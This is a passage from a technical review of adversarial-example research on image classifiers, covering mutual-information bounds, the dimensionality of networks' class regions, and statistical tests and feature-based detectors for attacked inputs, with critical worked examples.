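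Better estimators can't remove every difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that returns a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that with $N\ge50$ samples, the value it returns is, with probability at least 96%, no greater than

$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

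With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, an estimator can therefore guarantee at most about 27 nats, or 38 bits, of information, while each uncompressed image takes up 24,576 bits. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. An event with a probability of $1/N$ has at least a one in four chance of never appearing in $N$ samples, yet it can greatly change the true value. A method guaranteed never to overstate the information has to allow for such events. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. An estimator without a guarantee may still be accurate, and they propose one that subtracts one entropy estimate from another.

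### Information in training and in robot control

In *InfoAT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the information bottleneck to guide adversarial training. They observed that images with high mutual information between input and features are easier to attack, and gave those images more weight. Because they couldn't compute the mutual information for a single image, they used the entropy of the network's predicted class probabilities instead.

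They justify the replacement by arguing that this entropy is a lower bound on the information, but they confuse two quantities. The information in a prediction is its entropy over all images minus its average entropy once the image is known. The entropy of the probabilities that a network assigns to one image belongs to the second term, which they set to zero. Their weights therefore measure how unsure the network is about an image. When the network is unsure, its margin is small, and that alone makes the image easy to attack.

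The benefit also depends on the attack. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, InfoAT had 57.95% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 53.92% for TRADES. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the figures were 49.67% and 49.59%, a difference of eight images in 10,000.

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, applies mutual information to vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movement. Let $A^\star$ be an expert's action, $A$ the model's action and $\tilde A$ its action when an attacker changes the input from $X$ to $\tilde X=X+\delta$. Tai proves that

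$$\underbrace{I(A^\star;A)}_{\text{capability}}+\underbrace{I(A;\tilde A)-I(A;\delta)}_{\text{robustness}}\;\le\;H(A^\star)+I(X;\tilde X),$$

and concludes that a model has to trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget.

The inequality holds, but it doesn't imply a trade-off between capability and robustness. The proof limits each term separately, with capability at most $H(A^\star)$ and robustness at most $I(X;\tilde X)$, so raising one need not lower the other. In one of Tai's examples, a model that copies its input reaches both limits. The bound is also too loose to constrain current models. For OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, capability and robustness added up to about 8 nats at an attack budget of 8/255, while the bound was estimated at 3,927 nats. A version of the bound based on the model's image encoder reduces the gap to around 100 nats.

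The robustness measure hardly changed with the strength of the attack. It averaged 1.24 nats at a budget of 2/255 and 1.30 at 16/255. In earlier tests that Tai cites, an attack of the larger size cut OpenVLA's success rate on simulated tasks from over 95% to under 5%. After adversarial fine-tuning, measured robustness on one group of tasks fell from 1.37 to 0.16 nats at 8/255. Either the fine-tuning failed or the measure doesn't track robustness. The measure's definition allows for the second possibility, because a robot that always made the same movement would score zero even though no attack could change what it did. A robot that moved in exactly the opposite direction whenever it was attacked could score high.

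## The view that a classifier's categories have too many dimensions

Mutual information measured on natural data does not measure how a classifier treats inputs that never occur in nature, which include nearly all possible images. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented images that no person could recognise, some of them plain static, which leading networks of the day classified with 99.99% confidence, in one case as a lion.

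Salvatore and colleagues use such images to explain adversarial examples. They ask how much of the input space a network assigns to each class, whereas the views discussed so far are mostly about where an attack moves a natural image. If the network's "cat" region extends into almost every part of the input space, every photograph of a truck is close to an input that the network labels "cat". It then matters little whether the shortest path to that input runs along the data manifold or away from it.

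### Sampling a category and estimating its dimension

A network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ is the set of all images that it assigns to $c$ with high confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D:\;p(c\mid x)>p_0\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values, $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and the threshold $p_0$ is 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues draw samples from this set as follows:

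1. Start from static, with every input value chosen at random between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image slightly in the direction that most raises the log-probability of class $c$.
3. Reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network's confidence exceeds $p_0$.

From up to a million samples they estimate the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

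$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If three variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the ratio is 1.04, so a direction in which the samples hardly vary adds little to the ratio.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. The two distances become more similar as the dimension rises, so the median ratio falls from 1.41 on a two-dimensional surface to 1.035 on a 20-dimensional one. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues report it as a lower bound for networks.

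| Network | Input values | Network's category: participation ratio | Network's category: two-neighbour estimate | Natural images: participation ratio | Natural images: two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| Ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |
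| CLIP, descriptions of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so its perceptual manifold is defined for a text description and contains every image whose features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with those of the text. Natural photographs reach only about 0.3 for a vague description, so this set leaves out ordinary photographs of the thing described. When a string of nonsense letters replaced the description as a control, the estimated dimensions were about the same, which suggests that the estimates depend little on what a description means.

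Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not, which they call exponential misalignment. They argue that networks can't become fully robust until their categories have about as few dimensions as human ones.

### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, they replace the category with a filled ellipsoid of dimension $d$. Its centre $c$ and the starting image $x$ are independent random points in the cube of possible images, so each coordinate of $x-c$ has mean 0 and variance 1/6. The squared distance from $x$ to the ellipsoid has two parts. In the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, $x$ has to move the whole way, which adds $(D-d)/6$ on average. In the other $d$ directions, $x$ lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre and only has to cover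 whatever exceeds the ellipsoid's typical radius $R$, the root mean square of its principal radii. Together,

$$\mathbb E\,[\text{distance}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big)^2 .$$

Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes $R$ about 19.3. For $D=3072$ and $d=20$, the first term is 509 and the second is 0, so the distance is about 22.6, almost the same as between two random images. For $d=3060$, the first term is 2 and the second is $(22.6-19.3)^2$, or about 11, so the distance is only 3.6. But the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. When the team simulated actual ellipsoids, the squared distance at full dimension was about 50, so the distance was about 7.

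Both distances are small compared with 22.6 but larger than the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows, so an attacker usually could not reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid.

The model also undermines the claim that robustness requires low dimension. In the model, either low dimension or small size is enough to keep a category far from a random image. For example, a ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would typically be 21.6 away, almost as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

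### The comparison across 18 networks

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks should have categories that are lower in dimension and further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and found both effects. The average participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks and the two-neighbour estimate to about 150, both still far above the values for natural images. The squared distance from a random image to the category rose from near zero to about 600. Results on ImageNet networks followed the same pattern.

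Samples from ordinary networks look like static, but in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples for the three classes of lowest dimension are recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer (participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80). Even so, the directions in which a robust network's samples vary most match the directions in which natural images vary most hardly better than chance.

The two estimates sometimes disagree about which categories have more dimensions. Horse and dog have nearly equal participation ratios in that network, but their two-neighbour estimates are at least 89 for horse and at least 138 for dog. Since these are lower bounds that still grow with the number of samples, the true gap could be wider or vanish. Salvatore and colleagues expect the ranking of whole networks to hold, because it stayed the same at every sample size they tried.

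A network with 43.21% robust accuracy fits the hypothesis less well. Its participation ratios run from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of its samples are recognisable. Adversarial training gave it well over half the robustness of the best networks, but left at least one category with nearly as many dimensions as in an ordinary network. A large fall in dimension may accompany later gains in robustness, but a network can evidently reach 43% without one in every class.

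The evidence is also correlational. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to lower the dimension of its categories. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs change less steeply with its input and moves the decision boundary away from images, and either change could both increase robustness and reduce the dimension.

The comparison does count against explanations based only on the number of input values, since that number is the same for all 18 networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input values grows, but leaves open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. In the same experiments, forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly larger perturbations than forcing any wrong answer. This result supports the idea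 that images lie close to many classes at once, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of dimension.

### How much of the dimension comes from the static?

Every sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. A small change to the noise is enough for an ordinary network to classify it with high confidence, so the finished sample is still mostly noise.

With no network involved, the participation ratio estimated from $N$ images of pure static is about $D/(1+D/N)$. This is below $D$ because a finite sample never looks perfectly even. With a million images, the formula gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for their ordinary networks. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the categories from their figures, except that static lies close to them.

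Other starting points would give very different participation ratios, even for the same network and category. If the search began from natural photographs and again changed them only slightly, the ratio would stay close to that of the photographs, which is about 10. Starting from images of a single uniform colour would give about 3, one for each colour channel. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their distance measurements from natural images, and the results closely tracked those from static, but this comparison did not cover dimension.

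Starting the search from static also accounts for part of the relation between dimension and distance. A search that ends close to its starting point keeps most of the static's variation, so a short distance almost guarantees a high participation ratio. In the most robust networks the search travels much further, so their lower ratios are probably better evidence about the networks themselves.

Paiton and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from real images. They found that the decision boundary was close to these images in at least 50 perpendicular directions, and recorded which wrong classes the short perturbations led to. For an ordinary network, the wrong classes found around each image were about as varied as a mixture of two to six equally common classes, depending on the true class. Adversarial training made the mixture more varied for eight of the ten classes. The search stopped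 at the nearest error of any kind, so the classes it didn't reach may have been only a little further away.

### Dimension, volume and confidence

High dimension does not imply large volume. The million samples have a participation ratio of about 3,060, yet a finite set of points has no volume. A category could likewise consist of thin threads that pass close to every image while filling almost none of the space. Such threads would be enough to produce adversarial examples, but they would not support the claim about exponentially many images. Salvatore and colleagues estimate the volume of an ordinary network's category, but they assume that it is an ellipsoid.

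In the strict mathematical sense, every network's categories have the same dimension. A network's confidence varies continuously with the input, so if it exceeds 0.9 at one image, it also exceeds 0.9 throughout some small ball around that image, which has all 3,072 dimensions. The same would be true of a perfectly robust network, and it is true of people, who still see a cat after every pixel has changed a little. The estimates of 10 and 20 describe the photographs in a dataset, which are only a small part of what people would accept as a cat, and Salvatore and colleagues never measured the human category itself.

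The fixed confidence threshold is another problem, because a network's confidence can change without affecting its robustness. For example, doubling all the scores of a two-class network raises a confidence of 75% to 90%. The network's answers and robust accuracy stay the same, but its perceptual manifold grows to include every input that used to be above 75%. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about test images, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident about those they classify correctly. A 90% threshold therefore excludes a typical natural image from a robust network's category, and some of the trend across the 18 networks may reflect confidence instead of robustness. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would help separate the two.

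Even a correct measurement of volume would not determine how robust a classifier is. In the three-dimensional example where natural data have $x_3=0$, let each coordinate run from −1 to 1, and suppose one classifier uses the score $x_1+20x_3$ and another uses $20x_1$. With the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, each confidently assigns 44.5% of the cube to the positive class, and the two regions have nearly the same shape. But an attacker starting from $(1,0,0)$ has to move only 0.05 to fool the first classifier, while changing the second classifier's answer requires moving a distance of 1 and crossing the true class boundary. Adding thousands of irrelevant coordinates would not change this. The vulnerability depends on how the region is positioned relative to the natural data, which is the question the reversal was meant to replace.

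### An earlier measurement with the opposite result

Two members of the team had earlier helped measure the dimension of categories by another method. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues took a random flat slice of input space through a training image of another class and searched only within that slice for an image that the network would assign to the target class with at least 50% confidence. Two flat surfaces in a space of $D$ dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. So if a slice needs at least $d^*$ dimensions to meet the category, the category's dimension is about $D-d^*$.

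For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimated dimension was over 3,000 for every class, so a random slice with fewer than 72 dimensions was enough to find any class. Choosing the starting image differently had no effect. This result supports large categories better than the participation ratio does, because the method doesn't simply return the variation of its starting points.

The method's result also differs from the participation ratio because it depends on how large the category looks from the starting image, and so on both the category's size and its distance. The full-dimensional ball of radius 1, seen from a distance of 22.6, would count as only about 6 dimensions, although its participation ratio is 3,072.

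By this measure, better networks tended to have higher-dimensional categories. Dimension rose with the size of the training set and the width of the network, and networks with higher-dimensional categories were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Training on randomly shuffled labels, which teaches a network nothing useful about new images, lowered the dimension. Averaging the predictions of several networks was the one change that both improved performance and lowered the dimension.

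Fort and colleagues did not test robustness to adversarial attacks, so their results do not directly contradict the later ones. Among ordinarily trained networks, a larger category may include more of the varied images that belong in it, whereas adversarial training may remove images that don't belong. But the two sets of results together show that a category with fewer dimensions is not always better.

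### Robust networks and human categories

If the remaining errors of robust networks come from categories that include many images of static, the networks might still agree with people about recognisable images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They searched the inputs of an image generator, trained on natural photographs, for pictures that two of the networks confidently placed in different classes. Sixty people each judged a share of the 1,008 resulting images by choosing between the two classes, and ten people judged each image.

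On images designed to make two of the four networks disagree, each network's answers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched those individual choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be near 50% because each choice agreed with exactly one of the two networks, but none of the four did noticeably better than the others.

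Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose divisive images, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The images came from a generator controlled by only 130 numbers, and people could classify them fairly consistently, so removing static from a network's categories would not by itself correct these disagreements.

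## Whether a set of adversarial inputs can be told from natural data

A classifier's higher error rate on attacked images shows that their distribution differs from that of natural images, as Kindermans and Staats argued. But measuring the error rate requires the true labels, and a classifier is only needed when those are unknown. Researchers therefore look for a difference in the images alone, or in the features that a network computes from them, usually with a two-sample test.

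### How a two-sample test works

The tester has a reference set $X$ of $n$ natural images and a batch $Y$ of $m$ images of unknown origin. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The tester computes a statistic that grows with the difference between the sets and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and researchers usually set it at 5%. The power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ.

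A permutation test supplies the threshold:

1. Pool all the images from $X$ and $Y$.
2. Shuffle them, split them into two new sets of the original sizes, and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat this many times, and choose the value that only 5% of the shuffled splits exceed.

If the null hypothesis is true, the actual split is one more random split, so it exceeds the threshold about 5% of the time, whatever the distribution looks like.

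The most common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that rates how similar two inputs are. For natural inputs $x,x'$ and attacked inputs $y,y'$, all drawn independently,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,[\,k(x,x')+k(y,y')-2\,k(x,y)\,].$$

Each kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features, and the MMD is the distance between the average feature lists of the two distributions.

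The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between natural and attacked inputs depends on which differences the kernel can detect. Suppose natural inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and attacked inputs are −2 or 2 with equal probability. With the linear kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, the average kernel value is zero for natural pairs, attacked pairs and mixed pairs, so the MMD is also zero. With the kernel $(xy)^2$, these averages are 1, 16 and 4, so the squared MMD is $1+16-2\times4=9$. The linear kernel compares the means, which are both zero, while the second kernel compares the mean squares, which are 1 and 4.

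Even a distance of 9 may not be statistically significant if the samples are small. The four numbers −1, 1, −2 and 2 can be split into a first pair and a second pair in six ways. Two of these splits give 9, so chance alone would produce this value a third of the time. With two copies of each number, only 2 of the 70 possible splits give 9, which is rare enough to reject the null hypothesis.

The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/b^2)$, gives an MMD of zero only if the distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect any difference. In practice, detection depends heavily on the bandwidth $b$. In the same example, the squared MMD is 0.31 for $b=2$ but only 0.0025 for $b=10$. With two samples of 20 points, chance variation contributes about 0.04 for $b=2$ and 0.005 for $b=10$, so the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance at the larger bandwidth.

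### A dispute over the same test

Grosse and colleagues reported in 2017 that a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test with a Gaussian kernel could detect adversarial inputs. The same year, Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and concluded that the methods relied on properties that were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. In their experiments, the MMD test usually detected no difference between natural and attacked images.

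Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, and it failed again. They attributed the failure to the kernel, its untuned bandwidth and dependence among the attacked images.

They replaced the kernel with

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y)+\epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images and $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the outputs of a classifier's second-to-last layer. The small constant $\epsilon_0$ ensures that the MMD is still zero only for identical distributions.

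The three-dimensional example with $x_3=\pm0.01$ shows why a classifier's features can help tell adversarial inputs from natural data. If the classes are equally common, an attacker who reverses the sign of $x_3$ on every input changes only how often $x_1$ and $x_3$ agree in sign, from 80% to 20%. With the squared kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$, the squared MMD between the natural and altered inputs is about 0.0003. If a network's features contain $100x_3$ instead of $x_3$, the squared MMD is 2.88. A classifier that relies on a faint pattern has to amplify it, which makes the change easier to measure.

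Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel's parameters by maximising the squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, because this ratio largely determines the test's power when samples are large. They tuned on 500 natural and 500 attacked images, tested on 100 random subsets of the remaining images, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

Adversarial images are dependent if, for example, an attacker makes several of them from one photograph. Four versions of the same picture contain less information than four separate pictures, so an ordinary permutation test sets its threshold too low. Gao and colleagues therefore used a wild bootstrap, which estimates the threshold by multiplying the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are correlated from one image to the next. But dependence makes a test reject too often, so it can't explain why the earlier test rejected too rarely.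 The correction also allowed for almost no dependence, because the setting they chose made the correlation between neighbouring random numbers $e^{-5}$, or less than 1%. The improvement in power must have come from the features and the tuning.

The new test had higher power than six existing tests against every attack tried, with 500 images per set and a perturbation budget of 8/255. It raised false alarms on 5.3% of natural SVHN batches, close to the intended rate. It still worked when the features came from a ResNet-18 and the attacker had targeted a ResNet-34. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) later measured the test's power on CIFAR-10 with batches of 50. Against AutoAttack, the power was 98.6% at a budget of 4/255 but only 16% at 1/255.

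The 2017 failure therefore does not show that natural and attacked images have the same distribution, since a test with too little power can fail to reject a false null hypothesis. But Gao and colleagues' later test succeeded partly because its kernel compares the classifier's last features, and an attack works by changing those features. In a ResNet-18, the discrepancy was largest in the late layers.

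### Spread instead of averages

An MMD test needs many images because the noise in the estimate shrinks as the batch grows, while the true difference stays the same. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the test by Gao and colleagues had a power of 91% with 100 attacked images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. In another, it had a power of 83% with 50 and 49% with 20.

Zhou and colleagues argue that attacks change the spread of the features more than their average. Their method, USAD, combines two statistics. The first, variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the features $f(x)$ are in each set. With a kernel $\ell$, the spread of the natural set is

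$$V_P=\mathbb E\,[\ell(f(x),f(x))]-\mathbb E\,[\ell(f(x),f(x'))],$$

which is how similar an image is to itself minus how similar it is to another image, on average. The statistic is $(V_P-V_Q)^2$, where $V_Q$ is the spread of the batch under test. For the inputs ±1 and ±2, the linear kernel gives spreads of 1 and 4, so the variance discrepancy is 9 although the MMD with the same kernel is zero.

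The other statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how each image responds to noise. Zhou and colleagues add random noise of standard deviation 1/255 to an image 200 times and compute the covariance matrix of the resulting features, which describes how much the features vary and in which directions. They calculate the MMD between the matrices of the natural images and those of the batch. USAD weights the two statistics according to how they vary together on natural data, and a permutation test sets the threshold.

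The table gives the power of each test on CIFAR-10 against a five-step gradient attack with a budget of 4/255. MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels, was the strongest of the MMD tests compared.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Response to noise only | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Spread only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
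| USAD (both) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The spread statistic alone accounts for the perfect scores. On batches of 10, the response to noise is less informative than MMD-DUAL. At a budget of 1/255, even USAD detected only 30% of batches of 50 images attacked with AutoAttack, so detecting an attack from a few images requires a large enough perturbation.

Combining the statistics helps when the attacker tries to evade the test. Zhou and colleagues modified the gradient attack to minimise the test statistic while still causing errors. With 10 images, power fell to 18.6% for the spread statistic, 38.8% for the response to noise and 81.8% for the combined test, USAD. With 50 images, USAD still detected every batch. A longer, 200-step attack that also kept the perturbations small reduced USAD's power to 44.8% with 50 images. The attacker can therefore partly control the spread of the features, as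 Carlini and Wagner's conclusion would suggest.

An attack is also harder to detect when the batch contains natural images. When 80% of a batch of 50 was natural, the spread statistic detected the attack 77.8% of the time and USAD only 35.0%. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the share of attacked images requires about four times as many images for the same power. Power depends on the two sample sizes, $n$ and $m$, through $nm/(n+m)$, which can never exceed the size of the reference set. With 100 reference images, enlarging the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises this number only from 33 to 91. Over this range, in a test at 8/255, USAD's power rose from 65.0% to 96.1% when one image in ten was attacked, but only from 5.0% to 11.1% when one in fifty was.

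### Do attacks spread the features out or pull them together?

USAD's power comes from a change in the spread of features, and in Zhou and colleagues' example the attacked features are clearly more spread out than the natural ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that attacks usually reduce the variance of feature means, and show this on CIFAR-10.

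The two teams measured different quantities. A convolutional network's inner layer contains many channels, each a small map of values across the image. Wang and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of each map and examined how these vary from image to image. Their plots show averages over 512 channels. Zhou and colleagues compared whole feature vectors, using a kernel that depends on the distance between them.

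An attack can increase the distance between images' feature vectors while reducing the variance of the vectors' averages. Suppose two natural images have the features $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, and an attack changes them to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The distance between the vectors doubles from 1.41 to 2.83. But the averages over the two features, which were 1.5 and 0.5, are now both 1, so the variance of the averages falls to zero.

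The networks also differed, as Zhou and colleagues used ordinary classifiers, whereas the plots by Wang and colleagues come from an adversarially trained one. An attack on an ordinary network can push an image far into the region of another class, but an adversarially trained network may allow only a small movement towards the boundary, where images of different classes have similar features. Nobody has measured both quantities on the same two networks, so this explanation is untested. USAD does not depend on it, because USAD squares the difference in spread and so detects both increases and decreases.

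Wang and colleagues also tried to restore the lost variation by inserting a module that randomly shifts and rescales each channel by amounts that depend on the variation within the current batch. When they trained and tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the module, its accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 5.27% to about 69%. Some of this gain may come from a weaker attack rather than the restored statistics, because the random numbers change each time the network runs and make the attacker's gradients noisy.

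Batch normalization provides another kind of evidence, because a batch that mixes natural and adversarial images gets a common mean and variance that fit neither group. If half the values are ±1 and half are ±2, the common variance is 2.5, and normalization turns them into about ±0.63 and ±1.26. With separate statistics, both groups become ±1. The training method AdvProp (Xie et al., 2020) uses one set of normalization layers for natural images and another for adversarial ones. Networks trained this way became more accurate on natural images.

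AdvProp supports the view that adversarial and natural images have different feature statistics, and that the difference is large enough to affect training. It does not show that the difference causes errors on adversarial images. Separate normalization could also help a network train on a mix of natural and blurred or recoloured images if their statistics differed similarly.

### Training on the discrepancy

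If a difference in distribution made adversarial examples harmful, removing it should help. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, start from a bound for a classifier with two possible answers. Let $R_C$ be its error rate on natural data and $R_A$ its error rate on attacked data. Then

$$R_A\le R_C+d_1,\qquad d_1=2\sup_B\big|\Pr\nolimits_C(B)-\Pr\nolimits_A(B)\big|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all sets of inputs, and $\Pr_C$ and $\Pr_A$ are their probabilities under the natural and attacked distributions.

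The proof uses the set $B$ of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The probability of $B$ is $R_C$ under one distribution and $R_A$ under the other, so the two error rates can differ by at most $d_1/2$. The same reasoning works with any number of classes. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Salvatore and colleagues, with error rates of 5.22% and 100%, $d_1$ is at least about 1.9 out of a maximum of 2. By this measure the two distributions hardly overlap, but a defender cannot use $B$ to detect the attack, because knowing which inputs are in $B$ requires their true labels.

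Zhang and colleagues can't estimate $d_1$ reliably from samples, so they use an MMD with a tuned kernel, as Gao and colleagues do. They train a denoising network to minimise both the classification loss and the MMD between natural images and denoised adversarial ones. At test time, the system measures the MMD between each incoming batch and a set of natural images. If the MMD is low, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, it goes through the denoiser first.

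On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the system correctly classified 94.16% of natural images and 67.53% of attacked ones. The most robust adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the comparison reached 63.38% under attack. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the system reached 53.85% under attack, compared with 42.15% for the best competing denoiser.

These results show that the discrepancy is useful for training, but not that it causes the errors. Zhang and colleagues also trained the denoiser on the classification loss and added random noise to its training images, and either could improve robustness without the MMD. The bound does not establish the cause either, because it applies to $d_1$ and not to the MMD. In the example with inputs of ±1 and ±2, the MMD with a linear kernel is zero although the two distributions share no values and $d_1$ is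 2.

### What a detected difference means

The bound guarantees similar error rates when the distributions are similar, but very different distributions can also have the same error rate. For example, rounding every pixel value in a collection of photographs to an even number changes no value by more than 1/255, so classifiers should answer almost exactly as before. But an unaltered CIFAR-10 photograph would almost never have all 3,072 of its values even, so checking for odd numbers separates the two populations almost perfectly. Nearly any systematic change to the images alters their distribution, so the finding that adversarial images are "different" explains little unless the difference also predicts which images a network gets wrong.

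For the same reason, a test of equality can flag harmless changes, such as a new camera. Zhou and colleagues applied their statistics to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of natural test images in the same ten classes. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the spread statistic flagged 9.75% of the batches and the response to noise flagged 7.77%. With thresholds raised so that only 1% of these batches were flagged, both statistics still detected a gradient attack at 4/255 more than 99% of the time. The attack therefore changed the features much more than this natural shift did. But CIFAR-10.1 is a mild test, and a defender would have to reset the threshold for each kind of harmless change.

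Testing a batch as a whole also does not identify which images in it were attacked. In the DDAD system, one attacked image among 99 natural ones would probably go to the classifier without denoising, while a batch with many attacked images would have its natural images denoised too. Accuracy on mixed batches fell from over 90% to about 80% when a small share of the images were adversarial, because the system often treated the whole batch as natural. Zhou and colleagues can rank images by their individual contributions to the spread statistic, but they control false alarms only for the batch as a whole.

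## Whether one input's distance from natural data can be measured

To judge a single image, a detector needs a score that rises with the image's distance from natural data, which batch tests don't provide. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues could measure this distance by projecting onto the manifold, but nobody knows the manifold of photographs, so researchers have tried several substitutes. They usually compare them by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked input as more abnormal than a randomly chosen natural one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

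### Distance between a network's features

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that attacked images lie off the data manifold, where training images should be sparse. They measured sparseness among the outputs $\phi(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer, expecting the manifold to have a simpler shape there than in pixel space. If the network assigns $x$ to class $t$, the kernel density of $x$ is

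$$K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\big(-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $X_t$ contains the training images of class $t$ and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum and one at $3\sigma$ adds only 0.0001, so $K(x)$ roughly counts the close neighbours in the predicted class.

This works only if the attack leaves the image far from the natural members of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore also measured uncertainty, by running the network 50 times with random parts switched off and recording how much its predictions varied. On CIFAR-10, an iterative attack that stopped at the first misclassification lowered the density of 76% of images and raised the uncertainty of 83%. When the attack continued well past the decision boundary, it lowered the density of 99% but raised the uncertainty of only 4%. A detector that combined both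 measures had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, with randomly perturbed images counted as harmless.

Kernel density treats all directions in feature space alike. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much natural features vary in that direction. The squared distance to the nearest class is

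$$\min_c\;(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix common to all classes. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has 0.1. A deviation of 2 in the first feature then gives a distance of 2, while a deviation of only 0.5 in the second gives a distance of 5.

The method assumes that each class's features are normally distributed and that all classes share the same covariance. Under this assumption, the class probabilities have the same form as the output of an ordinary network's last layer. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own prediction. But this result supports the assumption mainly where natural images are common, and a detector also relies on it for inputs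 farther from those regions.

A small classifier, trained on natural and attacked images, weighted the distances computed at several layers. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this method detected the Carlini–Wagner attack with an AUC of 95.84%, compared with 55.93% for kernel density combined with the network's confidence.

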